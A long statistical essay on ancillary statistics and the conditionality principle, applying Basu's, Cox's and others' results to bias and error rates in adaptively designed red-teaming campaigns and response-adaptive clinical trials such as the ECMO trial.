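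In a commentary in *Selected Works of Debabrata Basu* (DasGupta, 2011), Philip Dawid explains why people had expected a largest ancillary, one from which all the others could be computed. Conditioning on an ancillary also conditions on everything computed from it, so a largest ancillary would settle which one to use. Basu proved that any ancillary can be extended to a maximal one, which no other ancillary refines, but a problem can have several of these. Two statistics can each have a distribution that doesn't depend on the parameter while their joint distribution does, so an analyst can't always resolve a disagreement between two ancillaries by conditioning on both.

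### One roll of a die

Basu gave an example with a single roll of a biased die. The faces 1 to 6 have probabilities

(1 − θ)/12, (2 − θ)/12, (3 − θ)/12, (1 + θ)/12, (2 + θ)/12, (3 + θ)/12,

where θ is unknown and lies between 0 and 1. Put each of the low faces (1, 2, 3) in a pair with one of the high faces (4, 5, 6). In the total probability of any such pair θ cancels, so a statistic that records only which pair came up is ancillary. There are six ways of forming the pairs, and each gives a maximal ancillary.

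Suppose the roll is a 1. What the analyst then compares it with depends on the partner of face 1.

| Partner of face 1 | Probability of the pair | Probability of a 1, given the pair | The same at θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/6 | (1 − θ)/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/4 | (1 − θ)/3 | 1/3 |
| 6 | 1/3 | (1 − θ)/4 | 1/4 |

The maximum likelihood estimate, the value of θ that makes the observed roll most probable, is 0 after any low face and 1 after any high one. If θ really is 0, an analyst who pairs 1 with 4 will say that this estimate is right half the time, and an analyst who pairs 1 with 6 will say a quarter of the time. They have the same data and the same model, and both have conditioned on a maximal ancillary. Combining their two ancillaries doesn't help, because the only face in both pairs is 1, so they would be conditioning on the roll itself. (All three conditional probabilities contain the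 same factor, 1 − θ, so methods that use only the likelihood avoid the problem, and Basu ended up preferring those.)

With more rolls, the disagreement can change the result of a test. Suppose three rolls all come up 4, and the analyst tests θ = 0 against larger values by counting high faces. At θ = 0, the conditional probability of three high faces is 1/8 if the partner of 4 is 1, 1/27 if it is 2, and 1/64 if it is 3. At the 5% level, the analyst therefore rejects θ = 0 if the partner is 2 or 3, but not if it is 1.

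Each test keeps its stated error rate if the analyst chooses the pairing before seeing the rolls. If the analyst chooses it afterwards, the stated rate no longer applies to the reported result. Suppose θ = 0 in a long series of rolls, and the analyst tries only two pairings: 1 with 4, 2 with 5 and 3 with 6, or 1 with 6, 2 with 5 and 3 with 4. An analyst who reports the more significant result will falsely reject θ = 0 at the 5% level about 6.7% of the time. The excess is not large, but the analyst could defend either calculation by citing the conditionality principle, and a reader who saw only the final figure could not tell that the pairing was chosen after the rolls.

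### A coin and an outcome

An invented red-teaming case shows the same difficulty. A tester sends one probe from category A, whose failure rate *p* is unknown, and then tosses a fair coin to choose the next prompt. The result of the toss is ancillary. The coin matches the probe's outcome if it lands heads after a failure or tails after a safe response. The probability of a match is *p*/2 + (1 − *p*)/2, which is one half whatever *p* is, so the indicator of a match is also ancillary. But the toss and the indicator together determine whether the first probe failed. That outcome is not ancillary, because the probability of failure is *p*, and conditioning on it would leave nothing from which to estimate *p*.

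Before the second probe, Cox's definition excludes both statistics. As Battey points out in *Maximal co-ancillarity and maximal co-sufficiency* (2024), some authors call any statistic with a parameter-free distribution ancillary, while others, including Fisher, also require, as Cox does, that it be part of the minimal sufficient statistic. At this point the minimal sufficient statistic for *p* is the first outcome, so neither the coin nor the agreement is part of it.

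Lehmann and Scholz use the same defence on an example from Becker and Gordon. Each trial has four possible outcomes, two of which are always equally likely. The two competing ancillaries both depend on telling those two outcomes apart, and Lehmann and Scholz would merge them first. Otherwise, they argue, someone whose trials had only three outcomes should want to split one of them at random, just to have an ancillary to condition on.

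This defence does not work for the die. No two faces have probabilities that stay in a fixed ratio as θ changes, so no faces can be merged and the minimal sufficient statistic is the roll itself. All six pairings are functions of the roll and satisfy the strict definition.

It also fails for the red team once the second response is in, if the coin chose between two new categories, B and C. The analyst now needs the coin's result, because it determines whether the second response is evidence about B or about C. The minimal sufficient statistic therefore consists of the first outcome, the coin's result and the second outcome. Both the coin's result and whether it matches the first outcome can be computed from that statistic, so both are ancillary in the strict sense, but they still can't be combined.

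### Real coins and imagined ones

Almost every evaluator would condition on the category picked by the coin toss, not on whether the toss happened to agree with an earlier result. Basu thought this kind of preference was sound because he distinguished real experiments, which somebody could perform, from conceptual ones. When a coin toss determines the sample size, the statistician could have performed either of the possible experiments without the toss. With the die, one has to imagine that chance first selects one of three biased coins and that somebody then tosses it. Basu objected that the statistician has a die but no such coins.

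Sampling with replacement is a less obvious real case. A statistician draws *s* units from a finite population, putting each back before drawing the next. The number of different units in the sample is ancillary because its distribution depends only on *s* and the population size. Basu argued that this number is the true sample size. If all *s* draws landed on the same unit, an honest statistician would have to report the precision of a sample of one. Basu knew of no real experiment that could be split into real parts in more than one way, so he thought the ambiguity arose only with conceptual experiments.

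His last example was meant to show that uniqueness would not be enough either. A reading *X* is uniformly distributed between θ and θ + 1, and the statistician estimates θ by the whole-number part of *X*. The fractional part of *X* is ancillary, and apart from trivial variations it is the only maximal ancillary. If θ is 3.4, a fractional part of 0.7 means *X* must be 3.7, and a fractional part of 0.2 means *X* must be 4.2. Fixing the fractional part therefore leaves only one possible value of *X* in the reference set, so the estimate has no error rate to report.

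John Kalbfleisch made a similar distinction in 1975, between experimental and mathematical ancillaries. Lehmann and Scholz object that such distinctions go outside the postulated model. The six probabilities are the same whether someone rolled a die or picked one of three coins, yet on Basu's view the analysis should differ. Evans and Frangakis (2022), in *On Resolving Problems with Conditionality and Its Implications for Characterizing Statistical Evidence*, illustrate the objection with two statisticians who study the same θ using different randomization schemes. By coincidence, both end up with the same overall model and the same data. If each conditions on the randomization actually used, they report different results from what looks like identical evidence.

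That objection is serious for someone who wants evidence to depend only on the model and the data, but it seems less serious for a red team. The two statisticians did run different experiments, and an evaluator normally knows which random draws took place and can record them. The distinction also gives the expected answer in the coin-and-outcome case, but it doesn't help with a feature of the data that no random draw produced, such as the pairs of faces on the die.

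### Letting precision decide

In 1971 Cox proposed a rule for choosing among several maximal ancillaries that does not depend on how the data came about. As Lehmann and Scholz describe it, he reasoned that conditioning matters most when the possible experiments differ widely in precision. The analyst should therefore prefer the ancillary for which the conditional Fisher information varies most, as measured, for example, by its variance.

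For the die, Cox's rule selects the pairs 1 and 4, 2 and 5, 3 and 6. At θ = 0, knowing which face of a pair came up supplies information of 1 for the first pair, 1/4 for the second and 1/9 for the third. With the pairs 1 and 6, 2 and 5, 3 and 4, the figures are 1/3, 1/4 and 1/3. Weighted by the probabilities of the pairs, both sets of figures average 11/36, which is the information in an unconditional roll. The rule selects the first pairing because its figures vary far more. It selects that pairing over the other five at every value of θ, and after three rolls of 4 the analyst would have to report 1/8.

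Dawid judged that attempts such as Cox's and Kalbfleisch's to restrict conditioning to certain ancillaries were either unconvincingly ad hoc or did not fully resolve the difficulty. Under Cox's rule, the large variation in information is a reason to expect conditioning on that ancillary to matter, but it isn't obviously a reason to think that the resulting error rate is correct and the other five are wrong. The variance of the information also depends on θ, so in another problem the preferred ancillary could change with the quantity the analyst is trying to estimate.

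Two ancillary statistics can also tie. Another of Basu's examples has pairs of measurements, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an unknown correlation between them. The values of the first measurement are ancillary, and so are the values of the second, but together they are the whole data set. Their roles are identical, so an analyst could not use a rule based on information to choose between them. The strict definition would exclude both, but an analyst who routinely treats the explanatory variable in a regression as fixed is conditioning on one of them.

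Buehler (1979), in *Some Examples of Ancillary Statistics and Their Properties*, found a further complication in a four-outcome version of Cox's die. The maximum likelihood estimate and the ancillary are together sufficient for a single observation, but they need not be for four, because two different sets of counts can give the same estimate and the same value of the ancillary but have different likelihoods. An analyst who has chosen an ancillary may therefore still discard information by reporting only the estimate and its conditional precision. Buehler concluded that the conditionality principle fails to determine a unique reference set.

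### Stable ancillaries

Evans and Frangakis start from the idea that the distribution of an ancillary is supposed to be irrelevant, so changing it should not affect which other statistics are ancillary. They call an ancillary stable if it remains ancillary however one changes the distribution of any other ancillary in the problem.

None of the pairings on the die is stable. For example, suppose the three imagined coins for the pairs 1 and 4, 2 and 5, and 3 and 6 stay the same, but chance selects each pair with probability 1/3 instead of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The probability of rolling a 1 or a 6, which did not depend on θ before, becomes 1/3 − θ/9, so the statistic that pairs 1 with 6 is not stable.

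Evans and Frangakis prove that the stable ancillaries, unlike ancillaries in general, always have a largest member. Basu had identified it in 1959 and named it the laminal ancillary. It is the most detailed statistic that can be computed from every maximal ancillary. They argue that analysts should condition on it and on nothing finer. This removes the ambiguity but also most of the conditioning. They acknowledge that the laminal ancillary is often a constant. When it is, as in the die example, the analysis is unconditional.

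Suppose again that after a probe of A the red-teaming coin chooses between B and C. If the coin is fair, its agreement with the first outcome is ancillary. The coin is therefore unstable, and under the rule the evaluator may not condition on it. The evaluator would have to compute error rates as though the second probe might have gone to the other category. If the coin lands heads 51% of the time, the probability of agreement is 0.49 + 0.02*p*, so agreement is no longer ancillary. The coin then no longer competes with another ancillary statistic, and under the rule the evaluator should condition on it. It is hard to believe that the decision to condition should depend on whether a coin is perfectly balanced. Evans and Frangakis would presumably answer that a fair coin really does leave the choice open, but an evaluator who watched the toss has good reason to disagree.

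Hallin, Werker and Zhou (2026), in *Maximal Ancillarity, Semiparametric Efficiency, and the Elimination of Nuisances*, also look for a choice that is justified in large samples. They consider models with a parameter of interest and random errors whose distribution is unknown. The analyst wants statistics whose distribution does not depend on the error distribution. If each error has several components, ranking the errors by their first component gives one maximal statistic of this kind, and ranking them by their second gives another. In many such models the problem approaches a simpler one as the sample grows, and the simpler problem has a unique maximal ancillary. Hallin and colleagues choose the finite-sample statistic that converges to it, and show that this loses no precision in the limit. This justification relies on large samples, so it does not extend to one roll of a die or a campaign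 of eight probes.

### When the choice makes no difference

Basu also found a large class of problems in which nobody needs to choose among ancillary statistics. A sufficient statistic *T* is complete if the only function of *T* with mean zero for every value of the parameter is the zero function. By Basu's theorem (1955), a complete sufficient statistic is independent of every ancillary statistic, whatever the parameter.

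The proof starts with any event *A* whose probability does not depend on the parameter. Because *T* is sufficient, the probability of *A* given *T* doesn't depend on the parameter either, so it is a function of *T* alone. The average of this function is the overall probability of *A*. Subtracting that constant gives a function of *T* that averages zero for every parameter value, and because *T* is complete, this function must be zero. Knowing *T* therefore never changes the probability of *A*.

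If *T* is a complete sufficient statistic, conditioning on an ancillary does not change the distribution of *T*, so an inference based on *T* is the same whichever ancillary is chosen. One of Basu's examples has two independent normal readings with unknown mean θ and standard deviation 1. Their difference is ancillary. It remains ancillary if the analyst reverses its sign whenever the sum of the readings reaches some fixed number *c*, and each *c* gives a different maximal ancillary. There are infinitely many of these, but none affects an inference about θ based on the sum, because the sum is complete and sufficient.

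The theorem also covers the simplest red-teaming campaign, a fixed number of independent probes from one category. The number of failures is sufficient. It is also complete, because the average of any function of it is a polynomial in *p*, which can be zero for every *p* only if all its coefficients are zero. If the tester also tossed a fair coin with each probe, conditioning on all the coin results, or instead on whether each coin matched its probe's outcome, would not change the distribution of the number of failures.

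The theorem never applies when Cox's definition supplies an ancillary, because a minimal sufficient statistic that contains an ancillary is not complete. For example, the indicator that a roll is a 1 or a 4 has an average of 1/6 for every θ. Subtracting 1/6 gives a function of the roll that averages zero for every θ but is not always zero, so the roll is not complete. The same argument applies to the identity of the instrument in Cox's example and to the identity of a randomly assigned grader. In these problems conditioning can change the answer, so the analyst needs some other reason to choose one ancillary over another. For the instrument and the grader, the reason is that each was actually selected at random.

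## Why the record of chosen prompts is not ancillary

Cox's experimenter could treat the choice of instrument as given because it was decided by a coin toss that did not depend on the quantity being measured. In an adaptive campaign, the tester chooses prompts based on earlier responses, and the probabilities of those responses depend on the failure rates the tester wants to estimate. An example with two probes is enough to show the consequences.

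### A campaign of two probes

Suppose a tester sends one probe to category A, which has a failure rate of 0.2. The second probe also goes to A if the first produces a failure, and to category B if the first produces a safe response. The possible results in A are one safe response, a failure followed by a safe response, or two failures.

| Responses in A | Probability | Design record | Observed failure rate in A |
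|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.80 | A, B | 0 |
| Failure, then safe | 0.16 | A, A | 0.5 |
| Failure, then failure | 0.04 | A, A | 1 |

The observed rate averages 0.16 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.12, well below the true 0.2. For a true rate *p*, the average is *p*(1 + *p*)/2. The bias is the same as for the earlier tester who stops after a safe response, because moving to B ends the testing of A.

The tester sends two probes to A exactly when the first response is a failure. The number of A probes is therefore 2 with probability *p* and 1 with probability 1 − *p*. This distribution depends on *p*, so the number of A probes is not ancillary. Lane (2019), in *Conditional Information and Inference in Response-Adaptive Allocation Designs*, makes the same observation about clinical trials that steer new patients towards the treatment that has worked best so far. The number of patients on each treatment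 is not ancillary, because its distribution depends on the treatments' success rates.

If the evaluator conditions on the record anyway, the observed rate averages 0.6 over campaigns with two A probes and 0 over campaigns with one. Neither figure is close to 0.2. In Cox's example, by contrast, both instruments give readings centred on θ, so conditioning on the instrument changes the precision but not the average.

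Fisher information measures how much of the evidence about *p* is in the record. In *The Cost of Sequential Adaptation*, Tarima and Flournoy (2022) split the total information from a two-stage study into the information in the decision made after the first stage and the average information in the data once that decision is known. In the two-probe campaign, the tester sends 1.2 probes to A on average, so the total information about *p* is 1.2/(0.2 × 0.8) = 7.5. The record is equivalent to the first pass-or-fail response, so it contains 1/(0.2 × 0.8) = 6.25. The other 1.25 comes from the second A probe, which happens in a fifth of campaigns and contributes 6.25 when it does.

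The record therefore contains five sixths of the information about *p*, and an analyst who conditions on it loses that information. If the record is A, B, for example, the only response from A must have been safe, so conditioning on the record leaves nothing to learn about A. The review *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I* describes the same loss in trials, where conditioning on something informative, such as the stopping time, deals with the bias but discards the information it contains.

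The record can reveal just as much in a longer campaign. The tester described earlier, who stays in a category after a failure and switches after a safe response, produced the record A, B, A, A, A, B, A, A. Anyone who knows the rule can work out the first seven outcomes from the categories alone, because each choice of category depends on the previous outcome. With the record held fixed, only the eighth outcome can vary, so the six probes of A must contain either three or four failures. The record reveals less under other rules. If a tester sends a pilot batch to a category and continues only when at least four probes fail, the record shows nothing about the pilot outcomes except whether at least four were failures.

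### Looking for any ancillary statistic

Lehmann and Scholz show that, for a single category, no uncertain feature of the record, such as whether the tester ever returned to the category, is ancillary. They assume independent pass-or-fail trials that stop if the first *k* responses are all safe. This all-safe run has probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, which approaches 1 as *p* approaches 0. Now take any event that has the same probability *c* for every *p*. If the event includes the all-safe run, *c* is at least (1 − *p*)^*k* however small *p* is, so *c* must be 1. If it doesn't, its complement includes the run and must have probability 1, so *c* must be 0.

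Given the numbers of failures and safe responses, the order of the outcomes has a fixed distribution. But without conditioning on those counts, no event defined from the sequence has a constant probability, except the impossible and certain events.

Their argument does not cover a rule that chooses among several categories, so this report extends it to that case. The extension assumes that responses are independent, that each is either safe or a failure, and that category *k* has an unknown failure rate *p*ₖ. The selection rule is deterministic, so the outcomes so far determine which category comes next and when to stop. The campaign has at most *m* probes.

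Under these assumptions a campaign must follow one of at most 2^*m* paths. A path with *f*ₖ failures and *s*ₖ safe responses in each category *k* has probability

∏ₖ *p*ₖ^*f*ₖ (1 − *p*ₖ)^*s*ₖ.

The rule for choosing prompts is deterministic, so it adds no factor to the product that gives each path's probability. An event is a set of paths, so its probability is a sum of these products, which is a polynomial in the failure rates.

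Suppose this polynomial has the same value *c* for all failure rates between 0 and 1. It must also equal *c* when every rate is 0. The only possible path is then the one on which every response is safe, so *c* is 1 if the event contains that path and 0 if it does not. When the rates lie strictly between 0 and 1, every path has positive probability, so the event contains every path if *c* = 1 and no path if *c* = 0. An ancillary statistic, whose distribution does not depend on the failure rates, must therefore take the same value on every path.

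The design record is constant only if the tester sends the same prompts whatever the responses are. So for a deterministic rule with a limited budget, the record is ancillary exactly when neither the choice of prompts nor the stopping point depends on earlier responses.

The proof still holds if the tester is sure that every failure rate lies in some range, such as 10% to 30%, because a polynomial that is constant over such a range is constant everywhere. The exception is a category whose failure rate the tester knows exactly, since its outcomes are then equivalent to tosses of a coin with a known bias. The proof also works for graders that use more than two grades, provided the probabilities of the grades are unrestricted, as Lehmann and Scholz point out for the single-category case. Independence matters more, because the probabilities of the paths no longer have the form the proof requires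 if the tested model's responses depend on earlier probes or the developer patches the model during the campaign.

The limit on the number of probes matters too. In a counterexample by Lehmann and Scholz, adapted here to probes, a tester sends probes from one category in pairs and stops at the first pair with one failure and one safe response. The two possible orders each have probability *p*(1 − *p*) in any pair, so the failure comes second in the last pair half the time, whatever *p* is, which makes that event ancillary but not trivial. The proof fails for this rule because at *p* = 0 the campaign would never end, so no all-safe path is ever completed.

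This ancillary statistic is of no use to the tester. The order within the last pair is independent of the number of pairs and the total number of failures, so conditioning on it does not change their distribution. The order is also an outcome, not part of the design record. The record here is the number of pairs, which depends on *p*, averaging about 3 when *p* is 20% and about 500 when *p* is 0.1%. Any real campaign also has a budget. If the tester gives up after three pairs, the probability of ending with a safe response followed by a failure is 34% at *p* = 0.2 but 6% at *p* = 0.02, so even this event is no longer ancillary.

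### Recorded seeds

Many selection rules use random numbers, so the same outcomes can lead to different prompts. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, represent such a rule as a deterministic function of the earlier data and a stream of random draws. For example, a computer might draw a number uniformly between 0 and 1 before each probe. If the rule gives category A probability 0.7 and category B probability 0.3, a draw below 0.7 selects A and a higher one selects B. The draws have the same distribution whatever the failure rates are, so the recorded draws are ancillary. They are also a real random selection in Basu's sense, because the computer actually made them.

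Whether the log is ancillary depends on which numbers the tester records. Zhang and colleagues' system picks categories using Beta draws, which are not ancillary because they tend to be higher after more failures. The uniform random numbers that the computer converts into Beta draws are ancillary. When a language model writes the prompts, the tester also needs to log the random numbers used to choose the words.

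Conditioning on the recorded seeds makes a randomized rule deterministic, so the proof above applies to the rest of the data. Lehmann and Scholz show that, apart from technicalities about events of probability zero, an ancillary statistic is maximal if no non-trivial ancillary remains once its value is fixed. The recorded seeds are therefore a maximal ancillary for a campaign with a limited budget, though there may be others, as in Basu's problem with the fair coin.

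Fixing the seeds does not remove the bias. Imagine that the tester in the two-probe campaign first tosses a fair coin. After heads both probes go to A regardless, and after tails the tester uses the adaptive rule. With a true rate of 0.2, the observed rate in A averages 0.2 after heads, 0.12 after tails and 0.16 overall. The evaluator should certainly condition on the coin, because a campaign that began with heads had a fixed design and needs no correction. But after tails the evaluator is back in the original campaign, with all of its bias. Under most adaptive rules few seeds, if any, produce a fixed design. (Methods that weight each outcome by the probability of selecting its prompt need the draws to remain random, so they do not condition on the seeds.)

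### Which way the averages err

Statisticians have studied this bias mainly in multi-armed bandits, procedures that divide trials among several options, called arms, with unknown average rewards. For a red team, the arms are categories of prompt and a failure counts as a reward. In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved that if the selection rule meets two conditions, every arm's observed average after a fixed number of trials is either biased downward or unbiased. The first condition, "Exploit", requires that if the rule picks an arm, it would still have picked that arm if the arm's observed average had been higher and everything else the same. The second requires that when the rule does not pick an arm, that arm's results do not affect which other arm it picks. The average is unbiased only if the number of trials an arm receives does not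 depend on its own results.

The bias arises because later probes correct early overestimates more often than early underestimates. If a category's first few probes happen to produce many failures, the tester sends more probes there, and the observed rate falls back towards the true one. If the first few happen to be safe, the tester goes elsewhere and the observed rate stays too low. Nie and colleagues hold fixed the random seeds and the results of all the other arms, and show that the remaining arm's average is still not biased upward. They average over the seeds only afterwards, so their proof also shows that conditioning on the seeds cannot remove the bias.

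Bowden and Trippa (2015), in *Unbiased estimation for response adaptive clinical trials*, derived an exact expression for pass-or-fail outcomes. If *N* is the number of probes in a category and *p̂* the observed failure rate, then

bias of *p̂* = −Cov(*N*, *p̂*)/E(*N*).

It follows because every probe of the category fails with probability *p*, whatever led the tester to send it, so the expected number of failures E(*N p̂*) is *p* E(*N*). The bias comes only from dividing by *N*, which is large when the observed rate is high. In the two-probe campaign, the covariance is 0.096 and E(*N*) is 1.2, so the bias is −0.08, which matches the drop from 0.2 to 0.12.

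Bowden and Trippa give an example of a common two-stage trial design that would suit a red team. The tester sends 13 pilot probes to a category, and 21 more only if at least four of the 13 fail. If the true failure rate is 20%, the observed rate averages 17.7%. This error is much smaller than in the two-probe campaign, and Bowden and Trippa describe the bias from adaptive allocation as generally small.

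The bias does not always fade as the campaign gets longer. Nie and colleagues simulated a greedy rule, which always samples the arm with the highest average so far, on two arms with means of 1 and 0.75 and a standard deviation of 1. The bias was −0.29 after 8 trials and still −0.2 after 1,000. A greedy rule can permanently stop sampling an arm after a bad start, so no later results correct its average. Rules that keep returning to neglected arms did better.

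### Stopping and reporting

Shin and colleagues objected that the title of Nie and colleagues' paper could mislead practitioners, because the paper's result holds only for an arm and a number of trials fixed in advance. Red-teamers often decide when to stop, and which category to feature in the report, after seeing the results. To study these decisions separately, Shin and colleagues imagined a table, filled in beforehand, of every response that each category would give, and asked what happens if one entry changes from safe to failure. Sampling is "optimistic" if the change never reduces the number of probes that the category receives. Stopping is optimistic if the change never makes testing end later, and choosing is optimistic if the change never makes the tester less likely to report that category. When the other decisions are not adaptive, optimistic sampling makes the observed failure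 rate too low on average, and optimistic stopping or choosing makes it too high.

The effect of stopping can be large. A tester who alternates between A and B and stops at the first failure in A will observe one failure in *N* probes of A. The observed rate 1/*N* averages *p* log(1/*p*)/(1 − *p*), which is 40% when the true rate is 20% and 4.7% when it is 1%. Selective reporting also inflates the observed rate. If ten categories each have a failure rate of 5% and receive 20 probes each, the highest of the ten observed rates averages about 13%. A companion paper, *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019), adds a fourth source of bias called rewinding, in which the analyst reports an average as it stood at an earlier time chosen with hindsight.

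When a campaign combines optimistic sampling with optimistic stopping and choosing, the direction of the bias is not obvious. Shin and colleagues determined it for lil'UCB, an algorithm for finding the arm with the highest mean. The algorithm samples the arm with the highest upper confidence limit, stops when one arm has received a large enough share of the trials, and reports that arm. The reported average is never biased downward, even though the sampling alone would bias it downward. A red team that searches for the weakest category in this way and publishes that category's rate will tend to overstate the rate.

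The categories not reported as the headline result have the opposite problem. Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020), in *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved that under lil'UCB an arm's average is biased downward in runs where the algorithm does not select it. For sequential halving, which gives all remaining arms equal numbers of trials, drops the half with the lowest averages and repeats, they found that an arm's average is biased upward if the arm survives to the end and downward if it is dropped.

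A campaign that finds no failures can understate the failure rate even when the testing procedure overestimates it on average. Suppose a tester sends up to ten probes to a category with a 20% failure rate and stops at the first failure. The observed rate averages 39% over all such campaigns. It averages 44% in the campaigns that find a failure, while the remaining 11% of campaigns find none and report a rate of zero. The procedure's upward bias is therefore no reason to trust a rate of zero, which is the result a developer would most like to quote.

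### How large the bias is in long campaigns

Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, calculated the downward bias for a family of rules that includes UCB1. This standard rule samples the arm with the highest total of its average plus √(2 log *t*/*n*), where *t* is the number of trials so far and *n* is the number on that arm. The second term grows while an arm goes unsampled, so the rule eventually returns to it. Relative to the standard error, the bias shrinks only as 1/√(log *T*), where *T* is the total number of trials, although it disappears much faster for a single best arm. The bias matters most when several arms tie for best, because the rule keeps switching among them as their averages fluctuate by chance.

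For two categories that both have a 20% failure rate, their formula gives a bias of about −0.2 percentage points after 1,000 probes, compared with a standard error of 1.8 points. The bias is about 11% of the standard error, and still about 9% after 10,000 probes. Few evaluators would worry about an error of that size in a single estimate.

The distortion affects one-sided tests more than two-sided intervals, where the errors at the two ends cancel to a first approximation. Wang and colleagues consider normally distributed outcomes with a standard deviation of 0.99, three tied arms and 1,000 trials. In that case, a test at the 5% level of whether the mean lies below some limit gives a false positive 6.8% of the time. An evaluator would use this kind of test to show that a failure rate is acceptably low, so the error favours the developer. Pass-or-fail outcomes have a standard deviation of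 at most 0.5, so the distortion would be roughly half as large if the formula applied to them, but Wang and colleagues prove it only for normal data. Their results also do not cover Thompson sampling.

According to *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II*, most adaptive clinical trials still report only the unadjusted estimate, partly because many people believe its bias is negligible. Whether the bias is negligible depends on the design and on whether one averages over all possible trials or only over those that ended the same way.

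### Too low in each category, too high overall

The bias within categories is easy to confuse with the overstatement that comes from pooling a targeted campaign, as when a tester finds 27% failures and the deployment-weighted rate is 0.4%. The two can occur together and in opposite directions. An example by Nie and colleagues is small enough to work out exactly. A tester sends one probe to A and one to B, then sends a third to whichever has the higher observed rate, with ties going to A. The biases are

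A: −½ *p*_A (1 − *p*_A) *p*_B  and  B: −½ *p*_B (1 − *p*_B)(1 − *p*_A).

With true rates of 30% in A and 10% in B, the observed rates average 28.95% and 6.85%, so both are too low. The third probe goes to B only if A's response was safe and B's was a failure, which happens in 7% of campaigns. A therefore receives 1.93 probes on average and B 1.07. The pooled failure rate averages (1.93 × 0.30 + 1.07 × 0.10)/3 = 22.9%, above the 20% that an equal mix would give.

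The pooled rate always has a denominator of 3, so dividing by it introduces no bias. Its average is the mean of the true rates, weighted by each category's share of the probes. A tester who follows up failures usually gives the weaker categories more weight, though this is not guaranteed in so short a campaign. If A has the 10% rate and B the 30% rate, the tie-break favours the safer category and the pooled rate averages 18.5%. The rate within a single category involves no such weights. It is biased because its denominator, the number of probes in that category, depends on the early outcomes.

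An evaluator who corrects only the weights can therefore turn an overestimate into an underestimate. Suppose A and B are equally common in use, so the deployment-weighted rate is 20%. The evaluator notices that A received too many probes and replaces the pooled rate with the simple mean of the two observed category rates. On average, this estimate is 17.9%, which makes the model look safer than it is.

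## Conditioning on the design record anyway

The case for conditioning usually rests on two claims. The first is that holding a feature of the data fixed loses no information about the unknown parameter, which is true if the feature is ancillary. The second is that error rates computed with the feature held fixed are correct for the data sets that share it. This second claim requires only the correct conditional distribution of the remaining data, not ancillarity, so it can hold for the design record too.

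In the two-probe campaign, once we condition on the record A, B, the data carry no information about A's failure rate, so an interval for that rate has 95% coverage among campaigns with that record only if it runs from 0 to 100%, which makes it useless. With the record A, A, the second probe still fails with probability *p*, so an interval computed from that probe alone has correct coverage.

An evaluator may want conditional coverage despite this drawback. *Inference conditional on selection* gives an example in which one candidate has a true mean of 4, the others have true means of 0, and the analyst reports an interval for the candidate with the highest reading. If the analyst widens a 90% interval by the Bonferroni method to allow for the number of candidates, coverage is 98.3% overall but only about 81% when the analyst has picked the wrong candidate. Without the widening, coverage in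 those cases is zero. A red team that picked wrongly in this way would name the wrong category as the weakest and often give a wrong failure rate for it. *Confidence intervals for adaptive trial designs II* (2024) also warns that intervals with good overall coverage can have poor conditional coverage, and that only conditional intervals guarantee conditional coverage.

### Eleven newborns and one control

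Statisticians argued over this choice when discussing a small trial at the University of Michigan. It tested extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), which oxygenates the blood outside the body, on newborns with respiratory failure. The doctors assigned treatments by a randomized play-the-winner rule. An urn starts with one ball for each treatment, and a random draw from it decides each patient's treatment. Each success adds a ball for the same treatment, and each failure adds a ball for the other. Eleven babies received ECMO and survived, and one received the standard treatment and died.

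In *On inferences from Wei's biased coin design for clinical trials*, Begg (1990) showed how much the p-value depends on what one holds fixed. This p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to ECMO if the treatments are equally good.

| Allocation rule assumed | Held fixed | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Urn | Sequence of outcomes | 0.051 |
| Urn | Numbers of successes and of patients on each treatment | 0.28 |
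| Urn | Sequence of outcomes and number of patients on each treatment | 0.62 |
| Complete randomization | Numbers of successes and of patients on each treatment | 0.083 |

The first and third figures are easy to reproduce. Only the second baby died. If the treatments are equally good, the urn produces the actual allocation with probability 1/26 and assigns all twelve babies to ECMO with probability 1/78. These are the only allocations that give ECMO all eleven survivors, and their probabilities add up to 5.1%. If we also hold the numbers of patients fixed at eleven on ECMO and one on the standard treatment, twelve allocations are possible. Their total probability is 6.2%, and the actual allocation accounts for 3.8 percentage points of that, or 62%. Given that only one baby received the standard treatment, it was most likely to be the baby who died, because a death on that treatment raises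 the probability that the urn assigns later babies to ECMO.

Wei, Smythe and colleagues (1990), in *Statistical Inference with Data-Dependent Treatment Allocation Rules*, favoured unconditional analysis. They found that exact unconditional intervals performed much better than conditional ones in small and moderate-sized trials. They also concluded that analysts should not ignore the allocation rule.

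According to Lane, Begg objected that unconditional analysis has to rank results from trials with very different allocations. The calculation behind the 5.1%, for example, treats a trial with no controls as evidence for ECMO at least as strong as the actual trial, although such a trial would contain no comparison. A red team faces the same problem if it ranks campaigns by observed failure rate. One failure in one probe is a higher rate than 40 failures in 50, but much weaker evidence that the true rate exceeds 50%. The problem would not arise if every campaign in the reference set sent the same number of probes to each category.

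According to *Exact statistical analysis for response-adaptive clinical trials* (Baas, Jacko and Villar, 2024), Begg therefore recommended conditioning on the number of patients given each treatment. Thomas Fleming replied that this could lose information about the treatment's effect, and suggested conditioning only on the total number of successes. Fleming's worry seems justified in the Michigan trial. Most of the evidence for ECMO is that the urn kept choosing it, so the 0.62 mainly reflects how little evidence remains after conditioning.

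### When conditioning gives shorter intervals

Lane disproved the conclusion, which many statisticians had drawn from examples like this, that conditional analysis is always less precise. For some allocations, the outcomes contain more Fisher information with the allocation held fixed than the same numbers of patients would provide in a trial with fixed allocation. This can't be true on average, since the allocation accounts for part of the total information. But an analyst has one particular allocation, and Lane found no sign that the ratio of the two amounts of information converges to a constant as trials grow.

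Lane compared intervals for two success rates under three adaptive rules, with 25 or 50 patients and rates from 10% to 90%. The conditional method simulates many trials using the observed rates and keeps only those with the observed number of patients on each treatment. In 66 of the 90 cases, its intervals were at least as short as those from the unconditional method, a similar simulation that keeps every trial. In one case, with 50 patients, success rates of 70% and an urn that gained a ball only after a success, the unconditional intervals were almost twice as long. Lane suspected that Begg's ranking problem was partly responsible, because the unconditional method ranks simulated trials by observed rate alone.

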